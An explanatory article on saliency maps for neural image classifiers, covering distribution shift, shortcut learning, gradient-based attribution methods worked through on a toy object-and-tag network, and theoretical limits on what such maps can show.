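# Whether saliency maps reveal what neural networks rely on under distribution shift

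## What saliency maps, distribution shift and reliance mean

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, is a grid of scores that estimate how much each part of a neural network's input, such as one pixel of a photograph, matters to the network's output. People mostly make these maps for image classifiers, to check what a network has learned. They need such a check because a network can do well on its test data by picking up on something that happens to accompany the right answer, and it may then fail when the data change. Researchers disagree about whether saliency maps can reveal this problem beforehand, partly because words like "matter", "use" and "focus" have several different meanings.

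### Class scores and gradients

An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and outputs one score for each class it can name, such as "dog" or "car wheel". The class with the highest score is the prediction. A last step, the softmax, usually turns the raw scores (logits) into probabilities that add up to one. A saliency map explains one number, the target score, which is usually the logit of a single class. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the logit because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

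The gradient of the target score lists, for each pixel, the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter and the others stayed the same. If a pixel's entry is 3, raising its value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. If the entry is zero, a tiny change to the pixel has essentially no effect on the score.

Simonyan and colleagues start with a model whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A weighted sum also approximates a deep network's score very close to a given image, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient. Their map shows the size of the gradient at each pixel, ignoring the sign. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) describes one of the oldest alternatives, which slides a small grey square across the image and records how far the score drops at each position.

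An experiment in *Learn to Rank* (2026) illustrates what people hope to learn from saliency maps. The paper took a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it a little further after adding a small white circle to every training image of sunglasses. Accuracy on sunglasses pictures with the circle rose to 100%. The researchers then drew maps with a separate explainer network, which had been trained on the original classifier and never on images with the circle. Its first map highlighted the ordinary features of sunglasses. They adjusted the explainer to the altered classifier over up to five rounds, and the map shifted towards the circle. The first map would have reassured someone who didn't know about the circle, while the later one would have shown them that they should test the classifier on sunglasses without it.

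### Four kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is used on. A familiar input comes from the training distribution, and a shifted input comes from a different one. Four kinds of shift matter here.

**Corrupted images.** Blur, noise and compression damage a picture without changing what it shows. For a long time, the standard test was ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with this sort of damage added. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that such damage is mostly no longer a shift for networks trained on pictures scraped from the web, because the web is full of blurred and noisy pictures. They designed six stranger distortions, one of which rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, the images with these distortions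 were about 70 from a large web collection, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. Whether an image is shifted therefore depends on the training data and can't be judged from the image alone.

Distribution shift can occur when data come from a new source, such as a different hospital. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, trained networks to detect tumours in patches of lymph-node tissue from some hospitals and tested them on patches from another. Accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the new hospital. Some of that gap may not be due to the shift, because the new hospital's patches could be harder to classify. The results also varied by five or six points between training runs. Still, a drop of 23 points is large, and differences in how hospitals stain their slides are a likely cause.

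Under distribution shift, a network may meet classes it never saw in training. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows a photograph of an octopus to a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include no octopus. The network predicted "eel" with a probability of 70%. It had no correct class to choose, and the softmax divides the full 100% among the known classes whatever the picture. One of the saliency maps for this prediction mostly highlighted the animal, which looks sensible but doesn't show that the label had to be wrong.

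A shortcut, or spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data, but its link to the label can break or reverse when the data changes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes could appear elsewhere, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where the shapes were and not what they looked like. At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three also give the right answer on any new picture with the same layout, so high accuracy on familiar data cannot rule out a shortcut.

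That test broke the link between position and label. If the experimenters had put the stars in the moons' corners instead, they would have reversed the link, and a network relying on position would have been wrong nearly every time, much worse than guessing. A reversal can also affect only some of the data. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives the example of CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which very few men are blond. Networks trained to recognise blond hair typically learn to treat signs that someone is a man as evidence against blond hair, which leads to the wrong answer for the few blond men. Average accuracy can hide such errors. In a toxic comment detection task from Koh and colleagues, networks scored 92.2% on average but 56.0% on the group where they did worst, where groups depended on which demographic identities a comment mentioned.

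These kinds of shift can overlap. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and hospitals differed in how common pneumonia was. The shift therefore involved both a new source and a broken shortcut. Saliency maps look most promising in cases like this, because a token sits in one place and a map can highlight it, whereas a change of stain or a blur affects the whole image. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes a related difficulty: when features overlap, such as a background texture and a colour cast, a person looking at a heatmap can hardly tell which of them mattered.

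### Sensitivity, contribution and reliance

People often read one saliency map as showing three things: how sensitive the output is to each part of this input, how much each part contributed to this output, and what the network would use on other data.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an example to separate sensitivity from contribution. Two investments, x₁ and x₂, grow in ten years to C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. A customer who puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second ends up with $115,000. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would return more in the second investment. But the first contributed $105,000 of the final sum and the second only $10,000. Sensitivity and contribution therefore rank the investments in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct.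 *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that the two quantities also have different units, because sensitivity is output per unit of input and contribution is an amount of output.

In a network the gap can be even wider. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) considers a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, even though the feature accounts for the entire change in output from the baseline. The baseline is an "empty" reference input, such as a black image, against which some methods measure contributions. Everyday descriptions blur this distinction between gradient and contribution. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) correctly defines the map by the gradient, but then describes a high-scoring pixel as one the network is "looking at".

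A second customer puts $1,000 into the first investment and $100,000 into the second. The contributions are now $1,050 and $1,000,000, which nobody could have worked out from the first customer's contributions alone. The sensitivities are the same for both customers, but only because the formula is a weighted sum with the same weights for everyone. A deep network's gradient describes the network near one image and may be quite different at another.

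Only the question about other data therefore concerns distribution shift, because a shift replaces the inputs. Sensitivity and contribution describe the network's behavior on the input being explained. Applying them to a shifted input requires assuming that the network treats the same features the same way there. That may be true, but the map is not evidence for it. One drawback Bau gives for the grey-square method is that it covers one image at a time and yields nothing more general.

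In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows, after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images with sheep. On test images without the square, the network often mistook sheep for cows. For one such mistake, they drew a map with Grad-CAM, a common method that produces coarse heatmaps, and it mainly highlighted the sheep. The error was caused by the square's absence, which is hard to highlight. A gradient map might in principle light up the empty corner, since painting it red would change the score, but a viewer would see only a bright patch on ordinary background. Bacha and George had to go back to the training images to find the square.

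A network relies on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, changes its output. Testing for reliance therefore means changing the feature in the kind of data one cares about. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) did this for whole types of feature. When they smoothed away texture, a standard image network (ResNet50) kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, it kept 28%. This result goes against the 2020 claim by Geirhos and colleagues that such networks depend strongly on texture and largely ignore overall shape. That claim rested on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Burgert and colleagues object that a network may follow texture in these pictures because it is more conspicuous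 there, without needing it in ordinary photographs.

Their comparison is not quite even because, by their measurements, the smoothing left about half of the texture, whereas the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Some of the difference between 80% and 28% may therefore reflect how much of each feature they removed. It is difficult to change one feature while holding the rest fixed.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

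A map is faithful to the degree that it matches what the network uses, and plausible to the degree that it matches what a person thinks the network should use. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating the two, and the sunglasses experiment shows why. The explainer's first map was plausible because it highlighted the usual features of sunglasses, but it missed the white circle that the classifier had come to depend on. The later map shifted towards the circle, which has nothing to do with sunglasses, so it was more faithful but looked wrong.

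Someone looking for shortcuts in a network wants to see the maps that look wrong. Yet people tend to favour methods whose maps match their expectations, as Ancona and colleagues warn, and may discard a method that reveals a real fault in the network. The opposite error, trusting a convincing but unfaithful explanation, can do more harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees such an explanation alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes the explanation for the system's real reasoning.

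Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. If people could see whether a map was faithful, they would already understand the network and would not need the map. Comparing a map with an expert mask, a region that a person has drawn around the relevant evidence, doesn't test faithfulness either, because the mask shows what the network ought to use. Maps could also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. These explanations would help users make better decisions even though they are all false.

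That leaves indirect tests, such as erasing the highlighted parts of the input and seeing how the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating faithfulness an open problem, because such tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given network, task or kind of input.

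### How to compare two maps

Many experiments compare two saliency maps, and three measures of similarity are common. Intersection over union (IoU) compares the top-scoring regions. Suppose each map has 10,000 pixels and we keep the top 5% of each, the cut-off Simonyan and colleagues used to select pixels that surely belonged to the object. If the two 500-pixel regions share 250 pixels, they cover 750 together, and the IoU is 250/750, or 0.33. Two regions picked at random would share about 25 pixels, for an IoU of roughly 0.03. The result depends on the cut-off, and regions that don't overlap score zero however close they are.

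Rank correlation needs no cut-off. It ranks the pixels in each map by score and measures how well the two rankings agree. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. Because it uses only the order, it can compare methods whose scores are on different scales. But every pixel counts equally, so thousands of unimportant background pixels can outweigh the few hundred that a viewer would notice.

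The structural similarity index (SSIM) moves a small window across both maps and compares their brightness, contrast and pattern at each position. Identical maps score 1. Two mostly dark maps can score high because their dark areas match, even when their bright spots are in different places. A high value on any of these measures means only that two maps agree, which they can do even when both are unfaithful.

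## How to compute a saliency map

Most gradient-based methods begin with a forward pass and a backward pass through the network. The forward pass processes the image and records every unit's output. The backward pass starts at the target score and works back through the layers to compute how that score depends on each pixel. Training uses the same procedure, called backpropagation, to compute how an error depends on the network's weights. The methods differ in what they change during the backward pass and in how many backward passes they combine.

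A network with only two inputs lets us check each method by hand. Let s be the evidence for an object in a photograph, from 0 (none) to 1 (plain to see). Let t be 1 if the photograph carries a tag, such as the metal token on a hospital's X-rays, and 0 if it doesn't. The target score is

f(s, t) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 0.8s − 1.2t)

where ReLU, a very common step in image networks, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The score therefore climbs with 0.8s + 1.2t until it reaches 1, and then stays at 1. A map for this network has two entries, one for the object's part of the picture and one for the corner where the tag goes.

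Suppose the object and tag always appeared together in training, so (1, 1) is a familiar input and (1, 0) and (0, 1) are shifted ones. The network gives a score of 1 for the object and tag together, 0.8 for the object alone, and 1 for the tag alone. It would wrongly recognise the object when only the tag is present, and a good method should help someone find this error.

### Following the slope

The plain gradient is the simplest map:

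Mᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

A colour image has three values per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three absolute slopes. The method's main appeal was speed, because computing the gradient takes a single backward pass, while Bau notes that sliding a grey square over the image takes hundreds of runs of the network.

In the example, the gradient is (0.8, 1.2) wherever 0.8s + 1.2t is below 1, and (0, 0) wherever it is above. The map is therefore blank at (1, 1), even though the network gives its highest possible score there, and also at (0, 1). At (1, 0) the map is (0.8, 1.2), so its brightest spot is the corner where the tag would be, although no tag is present. This correctly describes the network's sensitivity, because adding a faint trace of a tag would raise the score faster than adding slightly more object.

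The blank maps come from saturation, which happens when the score levels off. To see how common this is, *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) dimmed photographs towards black and tracked the score of an Inception network, a standard image classifier. For most images, the score had already levelled off at a fifth of full brightness. The paper's hypothesis is that this happens only after a network has learned a feature well. If so, the gradient is likely to vanish for a shortcut that is easy and well learned. Saturation may matter less on simple tasks. On handwritten digits, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, found that a method built to deal with saturation did about as well as one that ignores it.

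Guided Backpropagation had a different purpose, which was to draw sharper pictures of what a unit deep in the network responds to. An earlier technique, the deconvolutional network, ran the layers in reverse to reconstruct such a pattern. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, found that it gave no recognisable structure for the higher layers of their network, which had no max-pooling (layers that keep only the largest value in each neighbourhood). Their remedy changes what happens at each ReLU on the way back:

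| Input to the ReLU (forward) | Signal arriving (backward) | Gradient passes on | Deconvolution passes on | Guided Backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient blocks the signal where the ReLU was off, deconvolution blocks it where the signal is negative, and Guided Backpropagation blocks it in both cases. Blocking negative signals is meant to ignore units that lower the score. Guided Backpropagation produces crisp pictures, but Springenberg and colleagues say the result is no longer a true gradient.

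In the example, the ReLU enters the score with a minus sign, so the signal propagated back to it is always negative. Guided Backpropagation sets that signal to zero and gives (0, 0) for all three inputs. The network can also be built as ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 1), where u = 0.8s + 1.2t. This is the same function for every input considered here, but Guided Backpropagation now gives (0.8, 1.2) for all three. The map therefore depends on how the network is built as well as on what it computes. Guided Backpropagation also fails a basic test of whether a map depends on the trained weights.

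SmoothGrad addresses the speckle in gradient maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved from one image to another so similar that a person couldn't tell them apart, and the slopes for a single pixel swung sharply along the way. They concluded that the slope at one exact point means less than the average slope nearby, and proposed

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ M(x + εₖ)

where each εₖ is a fresh sample of random noise with standard deviation σ. In words: make n noisy copies of the image, draw a map for each, and average the maps. They recommend setting σ to 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

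Smoothing helps near the edge of a saturated (flat) region but not deep inside it. In the example, smoothing with σ = 0.2 gives about (0.20, 0.29) at (0, 1), where the plain gradient is zero. This point is close enough to the edge that about a quarter of the noisy copies land on the slope. At (1, 1), only about one copy in 4,000 does, so 50 copies will almost certainly give a blank map.

The speckle that SmoothGrad removes may be faithful, as Smilkov and colleagues admit, since a network might really depend on scattered pixels. Their evidence for the method was mostly that the maps looked more coherent. The noisy copies are also shifted inputs for a network trained on clean pictures. Some contain impossible values, because noise pushes a pixel that is already at full brightness out of range about half the time. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.6% of the remaining speckle to such values.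 *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) lists the related methods NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the weights instead of the image, and FusionGrad, which adds noise to both.

### Dividing up the score

A slope is not a share of the score, as the example of the two investments showed. The quickest repair is to multiply the slope by the input:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains the product of the gradient and the pixel value as a rough estimate of how much the score would change if the pixel went to zero. Maps of this product also look sharper than maps of the gradient alone, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph, because an edge between black and white will appear in the product even if the gradient has no edge there.

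At (1, 0), gradient times input gives (0.8, 0), which is the object's contribution. At (1, 1) and (0, 1) it gives (0, 0), because the gradient is zero at both points. The method can also produce very different maps for two nearly identical images. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a unit that outputs zero until its input exceeds 10, and then outputs the excess. At an input of 9.9, the feature gets no credit. At 10.1, the unit outputs 0.1, but the feature gets a credit of 10.1 and the constant in the formula gets −10.

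Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sets out to divide the score itself. It gives the output unit a "relevance" equal to the score and hands this back layer by layer. Each unit j splits its relevance among the units i that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) ] · Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is unit i's output times the weight of its connection to j, and zⱼ is the total arriving at j. This is the ε-rule as *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) gives it. The small number ε prevents division by something close to zero and absorbs a little relevance where the contributions are weak or contradictory.

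At (1, 0), the score of 0.8 is the constant 1 minus the hidden unit's output of 0.2, so the hidden unit receives a relevance of −0.2. Its output is 1 − 0.8, where the −0.8 comes from the object. The object's share of that output is therefore −0.8 / 0.2 = −4, and its relevance is −4 × −0.2 = 0.8. The tag receives 0. At (1, 1), the hidden unit outputs 0, so the constant receives the whole score and both inputs receive 0.

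These results are the same as for gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues proved that, when ε is negligible, the two methods are identical in any network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs. The ε-rule therefore can't fix saturation in ReLU networks, although several papers, including one by Smilkov and colleagues, list LRP among the fixes.

Another rule, the γ-rule, gives extra weight to positive contributions, and people often use different rules for different groups of layers. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) objects that the user then has to tune the settings or the mixture for each dataset. An extreme γ-rule, which counts only positive contributions, still gives (0, 0) at (1, 1) in the original example but gives (0.4, 0.6) in the rewired version.

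Papers disagree on whether LRP maps depend on a network's implementation or only on the function it computes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* presents two networks that compute the same function but get different LRP maps, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the conclusion that LRP depends on implementation. But Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, class the standard LRP rules as independent of implementation. The answer seems to depend on the rule. In a ReLU network, the ε-rule is independent of implementation because the gradient is, provided the bias terms keep their share of the relevance. The γ-rule has no such guarantee.

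Integrated Gradients tackles saturation directly. Instead of measuring the slope only at the image x, it averages the slopes along a straight line from the reference input x′ to x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a black reference, the line is a series of copies of the photograph that brighten from black to the original. In the example, the reference is (0, 0), where the score is 0. On the line from there to (1, 1), the slope is (0.8, 1.2) for the first half and zero for the second half, so the average slope is (0.4, 0.6). For the input (1, 0), the line never reaches the flat part, and the result is (0.8, 0). For (0, 1), the result is (0, 1).

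The entries add up to the input's score minus the reference's score, a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, so checking the sum also shows how accurate the approximation is. In the example, 10 steps give (0.32, 0.48), which adds up to 0.8 instead of 1, while 50 steps give a sum of 0.96. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5%, though a translation system needed up to 1,000. It recommends adding steps until the sum is close to the difference in scores.

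Completeness fixes the total credit but leaves open how it is divided among the inputs. If we go from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by adding the object first and then the tag, the object gets 0.8 and the tag gets 0.2. If we add the tag first, the tag gets 1 and the object gets 0. Sarpong and Commey stress that every such path gives a map that satisfies completeness. The argument for the straight line is symmetry, since it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Some variants deliberately use another path. Blur IG, for example, starts from a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpens it.

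Integrated Gradients can also give no credit to an input that the network needs. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two inputs, so that the network needs both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. The method gives all the credit to the input with value 1. A network that required both an object and a tag could therefore produce a map showing only the weaker of the two.

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT also compares the image with a reference but needs only one backward pass. At each nonlinear step, it replaces the slope with the change in output divided by the change in input, both measured from the reference. At (1, 1), the input to the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is one half and the result is again (0.4, 0.6). Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was faster than Integrated Gradients and approximated it well in most of their tests, but not in networks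 that multiply features together.

### From pixels to regions

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) addressed a different problem, which was that maps for different classes could look almost the same. For a picture of a cat and a dog, Guided Backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog". An existing method, CAM, did separate the classes, but it worked only for networks with a particular final stage. Other networks had to be rebuilt and retrained to use it, which raised their error by about three percentage points.

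Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. This layer outputs a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. The method has two formulas:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏ )

Here Aᵏ is the k-th feature map and Z is the number of positions in it. The weight αₖ is the slope of the class score with respect to Aᵏ, averaged over all positions. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results, sets negative values to zero, and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because these probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes spread beyond the object.

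Suppose one feature map in the example marks objects and another marks tags, and the network sums each to get s and t. At (s, t) = (1, 0), the weights are 0.8 and 1.2, but the tag's feature map is empty, so the heatmap shows only the object. At (1, 1) and (0, 1), both weights are zero and the heatmap is blank. Here Grad-CAM behaves like gradient times input applied to patterns instead of pixels, and it has the same weakness when the output saturates.

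Grad-CAM's heatmap is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 by 14, so in a photograph 224 pixels wide each cell is about 16 pixels across. The heatmap can highlight a corner of the photograph but can't show what in that corner matters. Multiplying it by a Guided Backpropagation map restores fine detail but also introduces that method's faults. Another weakness is that Grad-CAM averages the slopes, which Bau sees no simple theoretical justification for, except that it works well in practice. If a pattern raises the score in one place and lowers it equally in another, its average is zero and it drops out of the map. HiResCAM, a later variant, skips the averaging for this reason. Grad-CAM also needs convolutional feature maps, and for transformers people often look at attention weights instead.

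### One network, three inputs

| | Object and tag (1, 1) | Object only (1, 0) | Tag only (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (0.8, 1.2) | (0, 0) |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | (0.00, 0.00) | (0.60, 0.91) | (0.20, 0.29) |
| Guided Backpropagation | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input; LRP with the ε-rule | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients; DeepLIFT | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.8, 0) | (0, 1) |

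The gradient vanishes on the familiar input, where the score is saturated. Gradient maps for only confident, correct predictions on training-like images may not show the tag at all, even if the network depends on it strongly. So a blank or speckled map is not evidence that a feature is unimportant.

With Integrated Gradients, the tag's share of the score is 60% on the familiar input, 0% on the input without the tag, and 100% on the third. The network applies the same rule to all three inputs, with fixed weights of 0.8 and 1.2, so it does not switch to the object when the tag disappears. A change in the map between familiar and shifted images doesn't by itself show that the network has begun to work differently.

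The Integrated Gradients map at (1, 0) is the most misleading one for anyone worried about a shift. Suppose a hospital that doesn't use tags tests the network and computes maps for its own images. Every map gives all the credit to the object, which is accurate for those images and looks reassuring. But the network would still give a full score to an image with a tag and no object. Integrated Gradients gives no credit to a feature that is absent from both the image and the reference, so it can reveal this shortcut only on images that have the tag.

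The gradient, by contrast, is useful when the tag is absent. At (1, 0) it still marks the tag's place, which shows that the network would respond to a tag if one appeared. As with the missing red square in the sheep pictures, such a mark is hard to recognise on a real photograph, especially among a lot of speckle. Using the gradient on images without the tag and Integrated Gradients on images with it covers more cases than using either method alone.

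Saliency maps are harder to interpret for real photographs than for inputs of two numbers. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows three maps for a photograph of a dog next to a book, which a network had classified as a greyhound. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps highlight the dog and some areas around the book, while the Grad-CAM map highlights only the area of the book. Without the formula for f, we cannot tell which map better explains the classification.

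### Choosing the target score

A saliency map is usually computed for the logit of a class, its probability, or the difference between two logits. Users of a classifier see the probability, which also takes the rival classes into account. But the probability flattens as the network becomes confident, which Kris Sankaran's 2026 course notes, *Saliency Maps*, give as a reason for using Integrated Gradients. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. This multiplier falls from 0.25 when p is 0.5 to about 0.01 when p is 0.99, which makes the map about 25 times fainter without changing its pattern. Differences in strength between the maps of different images would therefore partly reflect differences in confidence.

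Methods that divide up the score have a related problem. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a probability that depends on the sum of two inputs and is 0.5 for the reference. If the inputs are 50 and 0, the probability rises to almost 1, and the first input gets credit for the whole rise of about 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the probability is still almost 1, but each input gets only about 0.25, so the first input's credit has halved even though its value has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore prefer to divide up the logit instead of the probability.

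Choosing the logit avoids the flattening that the softmax adds, but the logit itself can still saturate. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* found that the logits of its Inception network also levelled off, and f in the example levels off without a softmax.

A map for a single logit also credits evidence that doesn't affect the decision. Suppose the example has a rival class with the score g = 0.8s, such as a second breed of dog that looks much like the first. At (1, 0), Integrated Gradients for f gives the object 0.8. But the object raises the rival's score just as much, so the two classes tie and the map for f − g is (0, 0). At (1, 1), the map for f − g is (−0.4, 0.6). The tag tips the decision, and the object counts against the class because f is capped and g isn't. A difference of logits is suited to asking why the network chose one class over another, which is often the question after an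 error, while a single logit is better for asking what evidence there is for the class at all.

With many classes, someone has to choose which one to compare against. The class with the second-highest score is a natural choice, but Shrikumar and colleagues suggest subtracting the average contribution to all classes instead. To turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 or a 6, they ranked the pixels by the difference between the map for 8 and the map for the target digit, then erased up to a fifth of the image in that order. Smilkov and colleagues also subtract one class's map from another's, but they first scale both to run from 0 to 1, which discards any difference in overall strength.

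The network may misclassify a shifted image, so the map can be computed for either the predicted class or the correct one. The predicted class should be used to explain a mistake. When shifted images are compared with familiar ones, the class should stay the same, or the maps will differ simply because they explain different scores.

### Choosing the reference input

Gradient times input always uses zero as its reference, but Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT let the user choose one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a reference that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image or pure noise. A score near zero isn't enough, because altering a photograph of a microscope very slightly can bring its score for "elephant" to zero, but a map measured against that photograph would partly describe the microscope.

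A black reference image is simple and standard, and it makes edges look clean, but a pixel that equals its reference always gets zero. Smilkov and colleagues observe that if black is coded as 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network correctly recognises the ball. The same would happen to a black tag. Sarpong and Commey list several common alternatives, including a blurred copy of the image, the average training image, and an average over maps made with many training images as references. A blurred copy keeps the overall colours, so the map mostly measures the contribution of detail. Training images are realistic, but each one adds features of its own.

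A reference image that contains features missing from the input can be useful. Suppose half of the training images have both the object and the tag and half have neither, so that the average training image is (0.5, 0.5). With this average as the reference, Integrated Gradients at (1, 0) attributes 0.4 to the object and −0.6 to the missing tag. With a black reference, the missing tag had an attribution of zero. Shrikumar and colleagues advise asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For someone worried about a particular shortcut, an image that contains it may be a good reference.

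Another option is to use the same picture without the tag as the reference. Between (1, 0) and (1, 1), the object gets 0 and the tag gets 0.2, which is exactly how much adding the tag to this picture changes the output. The tag got 0.6 with the black reference, and both values are correct because a tag's contribution is defined only relative to a reference. Maps made with different references therefore can't be compared.

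### Signs, smoothing and thresholds

Most methods produce positive and negative scores, so whoever draws the map has to decide whether to keep the signs. For gradient maps of ordinary photographs, there is a good case for taking absolute values. The gradient is positive for a white ball on a dark background and negative for a dark ball on a bright background, though both are evidence for a ball. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps with absolute values on ImageNet, but found the signs informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black.

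Signs matter more for contributions. Ancona and colleagues object that absolute values hide evidence against a class, and they confirmed that such evidence exists by showing that the score rose when it was covered. In the example, Integrated Gradients gives (0.4, 0.6) for the image with the tag, using black as the baseline, and (0.4, −0.6) for the image without it, using the average as the baseline. Without signs, the two maps are identical. But the signs may be unreliable. In the same tests, gradient-based methods often got the sign wrong for Inception V3, a large image network.

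Smoothing combines badly with absolute values. Sarpong and Commey show that if the signs are kept, SmoothGrad estimates the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network, so the map describes a definite function. Taking absolute values before averaging stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling, so the map instead measures how steep the network is nearby, in either direction.

A few pixels usually score far higher than the rest, and without a cap they can make the other pixels look almost black. Smilkov and colleagues set every score above the 99th percentile to that value. To mark out a region, some people keep a fixed share of pixels, such as the top 5%, and others keep every pixel above a fraction of the maximum score, such as the 15% that Selvaraju and colleagues used to draw boxes around objects. A fixed share makes regions equal in size and so easier to compare, but it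 highlights something even in a nearly blank map. A fraction of the maximum lets the region's size vary with the scores, but one extreme pixel can shrink it to almost nothing. At (1, 1), where Integrated Gradients gives 0.4 to the object and 0.6 to the tag, a cut-off at half the maximum keeps both, and a cut-off at 70% keeps only the tag.

Software often stretches each map to fill the colour scale, which removes differences in strength. The SmoothGrad map for the tag alone is (0.20, 0.29), and the plain gradient for the object alone is (0.8, 1.2). After stretching they look the same, although the second is about four times as strong. Maps to be compared across images should share one colour scale.

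## What a saliency map can establish in principle

The object-and-tag network is defined by a known formula, so its saliency maps can be checked against what it does. With a real network, people have to infer the behaviour from the map. Several proofs show limits on what they can infer, and these limits differ between saliency methods.

### Reading a map as a hypothesis test

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) treats reading a saliency map as a hypothesis test. The reader has two rival hypotheses about a network, such as "making this pixel slightly brighter would raise the score" and "making it slightly brighter would lower the score", and chooses between them by applying a rule to the map alone. The rule might be to answer "raise" whenever the pixel's attribution is above 0.3.

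Any such rule has two success rates, one for cases where the score would rise and one for cases where it would fall. Someone who ignores the map and answers "raise" at random 70% of the time will be right in 70% of the first cases and 30% of the second. The two rates add up to 100% however often a random guesser answers "raise", so a rule is useful only if its rates add up to more than 100%.

SHAP switches features from reference values to their actual values and gives each feature the average change in the score this produces, over all possible orders of switching. No rule that uses SHAP or Integrated Gradients to decide which of two hypotheses a network fits can guarantee better results than random guessing. For any such rule, there is a network that fits the first hypothesis and a network that fits the second for which the rule's success rates add up to no more than 100%.

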